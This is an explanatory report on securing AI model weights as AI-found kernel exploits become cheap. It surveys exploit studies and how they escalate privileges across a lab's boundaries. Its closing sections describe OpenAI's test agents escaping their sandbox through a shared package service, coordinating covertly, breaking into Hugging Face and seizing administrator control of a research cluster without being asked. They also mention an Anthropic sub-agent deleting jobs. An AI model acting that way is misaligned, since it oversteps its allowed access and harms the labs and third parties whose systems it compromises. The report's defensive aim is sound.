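# Protecting AI model weights when AI makes privilege escalation cheap

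## What model weights are and what stands between them and an intruder

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. A language model uses them to calculate its output from its input, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable hardware can run the model. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models secret and sell access instead. Customers send text to the developer's servers and get text back. Weight security tries to stop people, and increasingly AI agents, from copying or changing the weights without permission. It relies mostly on ordinary methods for protecting servers, many of which assume that an intruder who gets into one part of a system will struggle to reach the rest. AI models that find and exploit operating-system flaws cheaply have weakened that assumption.

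### Size, value and the problem of recall

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) describes model weights as sequences of numbers stored in one or more files. Engineers call a copy saved during or after training a checkpoint. Its size is roughly the number of weights (parameters) times the storage each one takes. For example, Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released for anyone to download, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes (TB) (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026). According to NVIDIA's page on the model, K3 uses a 4-bit format for its weights. At half a byte each, they come to 1.4 TB, and scaling factors and some higher-precision parts presumably make up the rest. At 16 bits each, the same weights would fill 5.6 TB. The closed labs do not publish such figures, though Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for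 Claude Opus 4.6 refers to "multi-terabyte model weights".

A checkpoint from the middle of training is several times larger than the weights alone. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024), which describes ByteDance's system, explains that a checkpoint also holds a high-precision copy of the weights, two running statistics for each weight that the training algorithm needs, and bookkeeping such as the step number. Lockwood's rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter, or about 45 TB for a model of K3's size. A thief who only wants to run the model doesn't need most of this data.

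Model weights are worth stealing because they spare the thief the expense of training a model. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to RAND, a thief needs only two more things to use stolen weights. One is computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The other is the architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. Many employees know the architecture, it is small enough to memorise, and a thief might infer it from the weights anyway.

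A developer cannot recall stolen weights. The thief can run them offline and make perfect copies, which the developer can neither count nor switch off. RAND counts one definite and one possible leak of this kind, involving leading models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting datacentres and weights, warns that whoever holds stolen weights can also remove the safety training. When someone merely misuses access, the developer can revoke their API key, a code that lets software use a model over the internet, but stolen weights run without one. In April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic learned that a few contractors had obtained an API key. They could reach models including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, which had been exposed for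 roughly two weeks. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

### One checkpoint's route through a lab

A lab cannot lock away the weights of a model in use, because weights are useful only after a machine has decrypted and loaded them, and a lab loads them in many places. OpenAI contrasts weights with cryptocurrency wallets and the master keys behind web certificates, which their owners can keep off the internet.

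A checkpoint starts in the memory of the GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic of training. That memory loses its contents when a machine fails, so the training job regularly writes its state to shared storage, and engineers keep saves from several points in the run. At this stage, the account that runs the job, the researchers with permission to use that storage, and the storage administrators can read the checkpoint. So can an intruder with any of their credentials. If the lab rents its datacentre, the cloud company's engineers and technicians may also be able to read it. OpenAI says controls must cover the risk from both these staff and adversaries who abuse their credentials.

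The checkpoint goes from training storage to research clusters for post-training, where smaller and more specialised runs turn the raw model into a usable one. It also goes to evaluation machines, often while training continues. Wan and colleagues used ByteDance's records to count how often engineers had to re-divide a checkpoint to fit a different set of GPUs. Over six months, on a platform that trains text, image and video models, engineers did this 1,870 times to resume pre-training, 13,080 times to move between stages and 19,844 times for evaluation. About 95 percent of these loads were therefore for something other than restarting the original run, and the count leaves out loads that needed no re-dividing. Under the platform's older practice, each re-dividing job also downloaded the checkpoint, rearranged it and uploaded a second copy, which then needed guarding as well.

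Reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, repeatedly copies the weights between machines. One group of machines generates attempts at tasks, and another uses the scored attempts to update the weights, then sends the new weights back to the first group. Jiang, Hsia and colleagues (2026), in *WeightBridge*, built a library for this transfer at Meta and tested it on models, the largest of which had more than a trillion parameters. They found that many existing frameworks send every generating worker a full copy of the model. *fabric-lib* (2025) reports transferring a trillion-parameter model from 256 training GPUs to 128 generating ones in 1.3 seconds. The size of the weights, which RAND counts in the defender's favour, therefore slows a thief only where a copy has to leave the cluster. Inside the cluster, every training, generating and evaluating job reads the weights, and anyone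 who controls the machines those jobs run on can read them too. An evaluation job has no reason to change the weights, but it runs test code and tools that the original training run didn't use.

The finished checkpoint is copied to inference servers, the machines that answer users. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) contrasts this stage with training, where the parameters change constantly and stay within a few tightly managed clusters. Serving copies are stable, numerous and often on rented hardware, and they stay unencrypted in GPU memory for as long as the service runs. Customers can only query the model, but the serving software can read its weights, and so can an administrator of the host unless special hardware prevents it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) notes that an attacker who controls a single inference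 server can leak the weights or return manipulated answers to users.

Some copies of the weights are not on this route. In May 2025 Thiergart said that labs sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own laptops, but expected them to do this less. RAND also considers on-premises deployment, in which another organisation runs the model on its own machines and its administrators may also be able to read the weights.

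### The boundaries

Several boundaries separate an intruder from these copies. The inner ones depend on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, devices and permissions. The table lists the boundaries from a single program outward.

| Boundary | What it is | What an intruder gains by defeating it |
|---|---|---|
| User account | The identity under which a program runs on one machine. The kernel checks it when the program asks for a file or device. | Files and processes of other accounts |
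| Container | An isolated group of processes that shares the host's kernel | Access to the host, and often to its other containers |
| Kernel | The software that enforces the separation of accounts and containers | Root: full administrative control of that machine |
| Virtual machine | An isolated computer with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor runs it on shared hardware. | The physical host and the other virtual machines on it |
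| Cluster manager | Software, commonly Kubernetes, that decides which machine runs which job and supplies jobs with passwords and keys | The power to start jobs and read secrets across the cluster |
| Identity system | The service that issues and checks credentials for people and programs | Whatever the impersonated person or program may open, possibly including weight storage |
| Network edge | The last point under the lab's control on the way to the internet | A route out for a copy |

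The container is the weak spot in this list. Containers start quickly and waste little memory, so engineers use them for almost everything, but all the containers on a machine share one kernel, and a single flaw in it can expose them all. Each virtual machine has its own kernel, and an intruder who compromises that kernel must still get past the hypervisor, which usually offers far fewer ways in. A microVM, a stripped-down virtual machine, keeps most of this protection with less overhead.

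An intruder does not have to cross the boundaries in order. Someone with a stolen credential that the identity system accepts may be able to access weight storage directly, without attacking a kernel.

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes how the company ran its research clusters at the time. It rented them from Microsoft's Azure cloud and used Kubernetes to manage jobs and Microsoft's Entra ID to check identities. Policies limited what each container could do, and some riskier tasks also used gVisor, which adds a layer of isolation around a container. Access to storage holding sensitive weights required approval from more than one person and expired after a set time. Internet traffic could go only to destinations on an approved list. Two years later the company judged this kind of setup too loose. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical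 capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation for any job that runs model-written code, the removal of potentially vulnerable shared services, and fewer standing privileges. It also describes a network designed so that compromising one job or service should not be enough to reach the internet.

### What root on one machine gives

An intruder with root access can defeat nearly every protection that software on the same machine provides. They can read and change the machine's files, inspect the memory of running programs, and switch off or falsify the local logs. If the machine is serving a model, they can normally access the weights in its memory. Jain and colleagues propose scrambling the layout of weights in GPU memory, but concede that an attacker with full control of the host's operating system can defeat any defence of that kind. The intruder also gets any credentials held by the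 machine and its jobs, which are often more useful to them than the machine itself.

Root on one machine does not give an intruder authority anywhere else. Every other machine, the cluster manager and the storage service each checks access separately, so the intruder can do only what the captured credentials allow. Narrow credentials confine the intruder to that one machine, but if an administrator has left a powerful token on it, the intruder may soon control the cluster.

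An intruder with root on one machine may not get a whole model. A server with eight of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so a model of K3's size would have to be split across at least three such servers, although the largest newer servers can hold all of it. Root also does not by itself let an intruder send data out of the network. OpenAI found that during a July 2026 intrusion by its own agents, outbound network controls blocked an agent that already had root on a virtual machine, and that the agent got past them only by exploiting a separate service.

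### Theft and sabotage

An intruder who reaches the weights can steal a copy, or can sabotage the weights or the training run by altering or destroying them, which doesn't require taking anything out. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) includes both unauthorised removal and malicious modification of weights in its definition of a critical safety incident. RAND's study covers only theft, and describes integrity and availability as important but outside its scope.

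Theft and sabotage call for different defences. Stealing weights requires permission to read them and a way to send out a very large file, so limits on outbound traffic help a great deal. Those limits don't prevent sabotage, which requires permission to write or delete. Unlike theft, tampering can be reversed if the lab notices it and still has a clean earlier checkpoint, though the lab loses the work done since. The hard part is noticing, and Thiergart warns of covert sabotage that degrades a model gradually and could set a developer well behind its rivals.

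An intruder with enough access to a cluster could deliberately destroy work there without copying anything, as an AI agent at Anthropic has already done by accident. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security researcher's commentary on the company's report, describes how an employee gave the agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check.

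### Why escalation comes second, and why it seemed scarce

An intruder's first access, called the foothold, rarely gives them the access they want. It might be an employee's account, a tampered software package or a container that was already running untrusted code, and it usually comes with few permissions. Under RAND's method for scoring attacks, running code on a random company device with no useful permissions does not count as a success unless it brings the attacker closer to the weights. To get closer, intruders use privilege escalation, which means turning limited access into greater access, most often by going from an ordinary account or container to root. RAND lists it as one of 38 attack routes, and Anthropic's February 2026 report lists it as one of six categories of attack on weights.

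Escalating to root often means exploiting a flaw in the kernel, which may be an N-day or a zero-day. An N-day is publicly known, but some machines still lack the patch, so defenders need to patch quickly. A zero-day is unknown to the software's maintainers, so no patch exists. Defenders relied largely on zero-days being rare. Finding one and turning it into a dependable attack took skilled people and a lot of time, and each use risked exposing the flaw and getting it fixed, so attackers had reason to save them for valuable targets. RAND gives $500,000 as an example of an estimated price for a flaw that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser. It adds that such prices are misleading for states, since a state that already has the staff and tools pays much less for each further attack. Zero-days were therefore much scarcer for criminals and lone hackers than for intelligence agencies.

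Labs built that division into their plans. Anthropic's February report aims to protect weights against most attackers other than states, and places nation-state attackers with "novel zero-day attack chains" out of scope. The August report kept the exclusion and said that no frontier developer could yet meet that standard, according to ai.rud.is. The reasoning holds only while other attackers cannot obtain new zero-days. In May 2025 Thiergart told an audience that someone had used OpenAI's o3 model the week before to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel, which had until then been considered fairly difficult for an AI model.

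## How cheap privilege escalation has become

In October 2026, seventeen months after the o3 result, OpenAI ran an automated search of the Linux kernel for flaws that would let an ordinary user become root. The search produced working exploits (programs that use a flaw to gain access) for 948 separate flaws, at an average cost of about $1,280 each. Anthropic and several academic groups have published smaller studies that also suggest privilege escalation has become cheap. These figures are easy to misread because each study counts something different and none estimated the cost of breaking into one particular, well-defended machine.

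### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, describes a pipeline of AI agents running on a cybersecurity model that the company had not released. Leong (2026) outlines its stages in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*. Scout agents search the Linux kernel's source code for places worth auditing, and analyst agents read those places closely and report anything suspicious. Triage agents then test in isolated virtual machines whether each reported flaw is real. Exploit agents try to use the real flaws to gain root access on a system with modern defences, and they draft patches for people to review.

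*$1279 за каждый root. OpenAI натравила ИИ на ядро Linux* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account of the numbers. The scouts picked 5,034 places containing 2.8 million lines of code, about 7 percent of the Linux kernel. In 12 hours the analysts reported 2,308 possible flaws, and in another 30 hours the triage agents reproduced 1,724 (74.7 percent). Some of the rest may also be real, because the agents ran out of time or lacked the right conditions to reproduce them. The exploit agents produced 291 demonstrations that leak information and 1,169 exploits that give root. Removing variants of the same flaw left 948 distinct flaws. The study took ten days.

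OpenAI's checks found that in an early run, 20 of 200 successful attacks had reached root through a different flaw from the one the agent was supposed to be testing. OpenAI tightened the procedure afterwards. The error is serious for a count of flaws, but it would not matter to an intruder, who would gain root either way.

The exploits ran on virtual machines using a standard Linux distribution with its protections switched on, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026). All 948 are local, so an intruder can use them only after gaining a foothold on the machine.

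The run cost $1,213,430 in API credits, or $1,279.99 for each of the 948 kernel flaws. Some reports round this down to $1,279, while others, such as *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026), round it up to $1,280. The total includes the dead ends and draft patches, which an attacker would not need, but not the salaries of the people who built the pipeline and reviewed its output.

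OpenAI had already done a similar run in July 2026 with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Radar Digital reports that the July run found and exploited 166 distinct root flaws for $513,690, or about $3,095 each. The October run spent 2.4 times as much and found 5.7 times as many, even though kernel developers had had three more months to fix flaws. The larger budget can explain part of the rise in the count, but not why each flaw cost almost 60 percent less. OpenAI's explanation is that stronger models find more vulnerabilities. Any improvements to the pipeline between the two runs would also be part of the explanation.

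### What Claude Mythos Preview did

Anthropic published comparable results in April, when it announced Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which researchers gave the model a list of 100 N-days, all memory-corruption flaws reported in the Linux kernel in 2024 and 2025. The model selected 40 as potentially exploitable, and the researchers asked it to write a privilege-escalation exploit for each. More than half of the attempts succeeded, with no human help after the first prompt.

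The model therefore succeeded on more than 50 percent of the flaws it chose, but only somewhere above 20 percent of the original list. Its training data might also have included descriptions of some of these flaws. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because the model wrote similarly sophisticated exploits for flaws that nobody had reported. They published two of the N-day exploits. Both need a network-administration permission that most hardened machines don't grant. They say they were also reporting several similarly complex exploits that use unknown flaws and need no special permission.

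The model also searched the Linux kernel for new flaws. A single flaw is often not enough to gain root on a system with all its defences on, so the model combined them. Carlini and colleagues count nearly a dozen cases in which it joined two, three or four flaws into a working root exploit. Many of the flaws it found could be triggered over the network, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them remotely. The researchers attribute this to the kernel's layered defences. But on FreeBSD, a different operating system, the model found a 17-year-old flaw and used it to gain root over the internet without logging in. The protections that would normally stop such an attack did not cover that piece of code.

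Opus 4.6, an earlier model in the same family, had a success rate near zero at developing exploits on its own. Given flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the new model did so 181 times. Engineers at Anthropic with no security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening for a flaw that would let them run code on another machine, and had a complete exploit the next morning.

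AI has found flaws in hypervisors too, so a lab that runs its jobs in virtual machines can't assume that its hypervisor is free of them. Mythos Preview found one in a production virtual machine monitor, the part of the hypervisor software that presents a virtual machine with its hardware, even though the monitor was written in a language meant to rule out memory errors. The flaw lets a malicious virtual machine write into the memory of a program on the host. Crashing the host this way would be easy, but the model could not build an exploit that took control of it. More worryingly, Calif's *An AI audit of FreeBSD* reports that in a few weeks, a team of its experts working with AI found five local privilege escalations and an escape from a virtual machine to its host in bhyve, FreeBSD's hypervisor.

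### Academic studies of Linux and Android

University researchers have tested models that anyone can pay to use, and have published their failures in more detail than the companies have. They generally started from flaws that were already public, which made their work easier than OpenAI's search.

*Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the cheapest result. It tested an agent running on GPT-5.1 Codex Max on 100 flaws from KernelCTF, a Google programme that rewards researchers for demonstrating exploits against Linux, so somebody had already exploited every flaw. For each one, the agent received only the patch that fixed it and a virtual machine running the kernel from just before the patch. It had to write a program that triggered the flaw, without internet access. It succeeded in 56 cases on the first run, at an average of $4.02 and 19 minutes per case, and repeated attempts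 brought the total to 64. The success rate stayed above half for flaws that became public after the model's training data ended, so recall cannot account for most of the result.

Triggering a flaw usually just crashes the machine, and Pu and colleagues counted a crash as a success. Getting from a crash to root is harder. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) tested an intermediate step, gaining one of the abilities that attackers combine into an exploit, such as writing to forbidden memory. Eleven combinations of agent and model each tried 45 tasks twice, once with a program that triggers the flaw and once without. Of the 990 attempts, 150 succeeded, or 15.2 percent. Having the triggering program nearly tripled the success rate, and Linux tasks were easier than Windows tasks.

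Results varied widely among the eleven combinations behind that overall rate. One combination solved 14 of the 25 Linux tasks without the triggering program and 23 with it. On Windows, it solved 1 of 20 without the program and 8 of 20 with it. The average gives some indication of how widespread the skill is among current agents, but an attacker would use the best combination.

Android is a good test of how well defences work because it runs a version of the Linux kernel and confines apps tightly. Many published techniques for attacking Linux rely on kernel functions that Android denies to ordinary apps. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) started from public Linux patches and used publicly available models to see which of the patched flaws an ordinary app could exploit. For the final test, they kept all the protections of a production phone switched on and required each exploit to gain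 root and disable SELinux, a set of access rules that restricts even root on Android.

After filtering out flaws that an app clearly couldn't reach, the researchers had 152 candidates. Their agents triggered 38 of these from an ordinary app and built working exploits for 17. Across 170 trials on freshly started virtual phones, the median exploit worked 90 percent of the time. They also adapted exploits to real Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones, where 12 of 14 trials succeeded.

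Android's restrictions evidently made many flaws harder to use, since only one candidate in nine ended in root. It's difficult to say how many the restrictions stopped. An agent could fail to trigger a flaw because the sandbox blocked it or because the agent wasn't good enough. With the 21 flaws that it triggered but did not exploit, it faced a spending limit as well as the phone's defences. The remaining 17 gave it root despite the sandbox, the filter on requests to the kernel and the protections of kernel memory.

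### What the averages mean

The cost figures in these studies range from a few dollars to a few thousand, mostly because they measure different things.

| Study | Starting point | Success | Cost per success | What the cost covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Kernel source code | Root on standard Linux (948 flaws) | $1,280 | The whole run, including failures and draft patches |
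| OpenAI's July run, in Radar Digital | Kernel source code | Root on Linux (166 flaws) | $3,095 | The whole run |
| Shehada and Qian | A public patch | Root from an ordinary Android app (17 flaws) | $321 (median) | Successful cases only |
| Pu and colleagues | A public patch | A crash (56 flaws) | $7.18 | All 100 first attempts |

The last figure is the total cost of the 100 attempts divided by the 56 successes. Counting only the cost of the attempts that worked would lower it to $2.49. The gap was larger when Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for just under $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

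OpenAI's $1,280 is the more useful number for a defender because it includes the cost of failed attempts. But it is an average over a bulk search that began with the source code and accepted any flaw that gave root on a standard system. An intruder in a lab's cluster usually needs only one exploit, which has to work on the kernel the lab runs.

As a rough calculation, suppose that exploits turn up at random, at an average rate of one for every $1,280 spent. The chance of having at least one after spending *s* dollars is then 1 − e^(−*s*/1280), which is 63 percent for $1,280 and 95 percent for about $3,800. If only 1 in 20 of those exploits would work on a hardened machine (an invented figure), the attacker has to spend $25,600 on average to find one that works, and about $77,000 for a 95 percent chance. If none would work on that machine, spending more on the same kind of search doesn't help.

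Real searches differ somewhat from this. OpenAI's scouts searched the most promising code first, so flaws in the remaining 93 percent of the kernel are probably sparser, and an attacker must first build a pipeline. But an exploit that works on one machine will usually work on every other machine with the same kernel and configuration, at almost no extra cost. A lab that runs thousands of identical servers should therefore compare the attacker's cost with the value of the whole fleet. Even $77,000 is about a thousandth of the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4.

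Access to source code also keeps privilege escalation cheap. Techzine, a technology news site, points out that source code reconstructed from a finished program is an educated guess, which makes logic errors especially hard to find. Attackers don't face this difficulty with Linux and many of the programs around it, because their source code is open. Closed software still offers some protection, but less than it used to. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview reconstruct the source code of closed programs and search it for vulnerabilities, which produced privilege-escalation exploits for desktop operating systems.

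The test machines were also unmonitored, so an agent could crash one, restart it and try again for hours. Repeated crashes on a lab's servers should prompt someone to investigate, but this gives limited protection because an intruder who knows which kernel the lab runs can practise on a copy elsewhere. The intruder's success then depends on how reliably the exploit works, and the median Android exploit failed about one time in ten.

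There is little evidence about how the model performs against defended systems. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. In one simulation, the model took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts, where every earlier model had failed. But Quinn reported for the news site Digit that the institute could not determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems.

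For comparison, OpenAI valued the exploits using past prizes from Pwn2Own and TyphoonPWN, contests that pay researchers for demonstrating new exploits. At those rates, Antipov reports, the 948 exploits would have been worth between $18.9 million and $66.3 million, or roughly $20,000 to $70,000 each. That is 16 to 55 times what they cost to produce. Nobody offered OpenAI that money, and each exploit would surely sell for less if 948 root exploits reached the market at once. The prize figures are better read as an estimate of what it used to cost to get a skilled person to do this work. RAND's $500,000 figure for a Chrome exploit isn't comparable, because that kind of exploit lets an attacker run code on a computer they have no access to yet.

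### Were root flaws always plentiful?

There is good evidence that Linux has always had plenty of root flaws. This partly supports the sceptical view that none of this is new and that competent attackers have always been able to find such a flaw. According to TechSpot (2026), kernel developers fixed about 500 catalogued vulnerabilities per release for several years before AI tools pushed the number to nearly 2,000. Most of those were never shown to be exploitable, but KernelCTF counts only flaws with a demonstrated exploit. By late November 2025 it had released 116 such cases for flaws disclosed since 2023. That is about 40 a year from a single reward programme, so a lab that assumed its kernel was secure was already mistaken in 2023.

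The objection is weaker when applied to who could exploit the flaws. Specialists wrote the KernelCTF exploits, and there were never many such specialists. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the independent research group Epoch AI, reaches different conclusions about finding flaws and exploiting them.

To measure exploitation ability, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some commentators had seen little difference between the two models, which Epoch AI attributes partly to tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and partly to benchmarks that were too easy to show a difference.

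It reached a much less confident conclusion about finding flaws. After Mythos Preview's release, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations rose above its 2025 level, by 142 percent in April and 262 percent in May. But Anthropic was also putting up to $100 million of API credits into Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations the model to check their own software, and a surge of spending on older models might have found many of the same flaws. When Mythos Preview examined curl, heavily audited networking software that other AI tools had already scanned, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

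Flaws were common, and AI models were already good at spotting them before April 2026. Exploiting them took specialists' time, which was scarce, but the models can now do much of that work. In ten days, OpenAI's pipeline exploited about eight times as many flaws as KernelCTF's releases had covered in nearly three years. KernelCTF counts only what researchers chose to submit against particular targets, so more exploits were in circulation, but the total would have to be far higher to close that gap.

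OpenAI's two runs give little sign so far that all this searching will use up the supply of flaws. The second run came after three months of fixes and still found far more than the first. A lab might still hope the supply will run out, because by the end of the study 299 of the 948 flaws were already under public discussion, and kernel developers had been finding some of them independently.

### How soon other people will have such models

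OpenAI has not released the model behind its October run, and Anthropic at first limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations. A company that sells access to a model can also refuse requests for exploits and cut off suspicious customers. It has no such control over an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

In an estimate dated 16 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open-weight models six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. Earlier that year, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Because the two ranges overlap, they don't show whether the gap is still closing.

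Open-weight models should have reached the level of Mythos Preview in October or November 2026, six or seven months after April. Some recent results fit this estimate. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. These were browser exploits built from known flaws, so they don't show that GLM 5.3 could repeat OpenAI's search of the kernel. Uren (2026) had already argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that advances in freely available models were making the dispute about restricting Mythos irrelevant.

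By the same arithmetic, an open-weight equivalent of OpenAI's October model would arrive in April or May 2027. That date is rougher because the gap comes from tests of general cyber ability, and OpenAI's model was specialised. Anyone who downloads such a model will still have to build the agents around it and pay for computing, but they won't need to spend $1.2 million unless they want hundreds of exploits.

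## The July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's own agents

During a test of hacking ability in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They then gained administrator rights on one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Nobody had asked them to attack these working networks. OpenAI's October search for kernel flaws, by contrast, ran on isolated, undefended machines.

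OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, is the most detailed public account of AI agents crossing a frontier lab's internal boundaries. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research separately investigated the agents' behaviour, but the compromise of OpenAI's cluster was outside their scope. The only public account of that compromise is OpenAI's, though the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings.

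### The evaluation environment

OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a given software flaw and retrieve a string of data as proof. It had switched off the safeguards its products use to block hacking, to measure the most its models could do. An unreleased research model, trained to be persistent, was responsible for most of the activity, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some were probably impossible.

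Each agent's commands ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with a command line and ordinary programming tools. A sandbox only executes the commands that a model issues, so it doesn't need to contain the model's weights. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. To let them install software packages, OpenAI ran Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog, on its own servers. Artifactory could download packages from the internet and pass them to the sandboxes. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called this environment "highly isolated".

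Artifactory undermined the agents' separation from each other and from the internet. Many training and evaluation jobs shared one copy of it and one login. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, note that the service does not hide one user's activity from another. Agents in training runs began leaving each other notes there in May, and by the end of that month they could make it send requests to the internet for them. On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over it.

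The agents' heavy use brought the service down on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared login from new jobs and blocked the known route to administrator rights. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

Agents regained internet access less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. Early on 8 July they reached an outside website through Artifactory, and later that day they found a new way to leave each other messages. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board over the following days, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

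On 9 July one agent gained root on the virtual machine that contained its sandbox, and a second did the same independently that night. OpenAI does not say how. The second agent then tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection, so the agent got out by exploiting Artifactory. It apparently did not need root on the virtual machine to do this, because agents had already been getting out through Artifactory the day before. OpenAI's first disclosure had put more emphasis on escalation, describing how the models moved through the research environment until they reached a machine with internet access.

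Once outside, the agents relied heavily on credentials that other people had accidentally published. They also took over an application that a customer of the cloud computing company Modal had left open to the internet, and used it as a base. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. Over the next three days, agents uploaded malicious datasets, which Hugging Face's servers processed automatically. This gave the agents production credentials and then the ability to run commands.

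The agents ran code on 41 production workers, gained root on at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one container to administrative and host-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a single stolen credential gave access to several clusters because a provisioning error had put a shared account in the most powerful administrative group.

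The attack was noisy and inefficient. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Security researchers quoted in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* described the techniques as old ones that a capable human team would use. But agents can try many more of them than a human team can, and they lose little when an attempt fails.

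### The compromise of OpenAI's cluster

On 13 July agents exploited another flaw in Artifactory and stole the key it used to sign login tokens, which let them issue themselves administrator logins. They left key material and the code for forging logins in parts of Artifactory's storage that anyone on the network could read. Six days later, agents running on a different unreleased model found this material during a separate test and used it to become administrators again.

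Also on 19 July, agents noticed that the host machine was running a Linux kernel with a recent N-day, CVE-2026-53362. They downloaded a public exploit, adapted it to the machine and escaped from an Artifactory container. This gave them root on the worker node, the cluster machine running that container.

Agents also gained administrator access to the whole Kubernetes cluster and started a privileged container with access to its host's files. They obtained tokens for OpenAI's cloud secrets store, its identity and access service, and its software build and test system. They used these credentials to create public load balancers, which direct internet traffic to internal machines and may have exposed part of the research environment.

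OpenAI's narrative describes the token theft after the kernel exploit, but its table of timed events puts the theft first. According to the table, at 14:43 UTC agents had stolen tokens from a worker's files and were using cloud credentials to read 956 secrets. They gained root on the worker node at 15:59, 76 minutes later. If those times are right, the agents did not need the kernel flaw to read the secrets, and patching the kernel would not have protected them. The secrets included Artifactory's master keys and credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. Responders, who had received an alert at 12:03, began stopping the tests at 17:37.

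### Which boundaries failed and which held

| Boundary | What happened |
|---|---|
| Separation between OpenAI's agents | Failed. Agents communicated through Artifactory. |
| Sandbox and container isolation at OpenAI | Failed. Agents gained root on a sandbox's parent virtual machine on 9 July and on a worker node on 19 July. |
| OpenAI's block on direct outbound traffic | Held, but agents went around it through Artifactory. |
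| Artifactory's own permissions | Failed in June, and again in July after the rebuild. |
| OpenAI's cluster manager | Failed. Agents became cluster administrators. |
| OpenAI's identity and secrets services | Failed. The services accepted stolen credentials. |
| Hypervisors | OpenAI reports no escape from a virtual machine to the physical host. |
| Hugging Face's access controls | Mixed. They refused some requests, but agents with stronger credentials got through. |
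| Hugging Face's software releases | Held. Agents could write to a private repository, but nothing they wrote reached a release. |
| Modal's platform | Held, according to Modal. The agents entered through a customer's open application. |

Hugging Face's access controls worked best where a credential carried few permissions. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent obtained temporary credentials for a production machine and used them to read information about that machine and its container. The cluster denied the agent's requests for wider listings and for secrets. Other agents, with credentials from accounts that had more permissions, read production secrets during the same attack.

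Modal told OpenAI that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". The agents had root inside the customer's container, and nothing published indicates that they got from there to Modal's other customers. This is limited evidence that Modal's isolation would withstand an attack, because OpenAI doesn't describe a sustained attempt to break out. The incident is also limited evidence of the hypervisors' security, because agents that already had a route through Artifactory had less reason to attack them.

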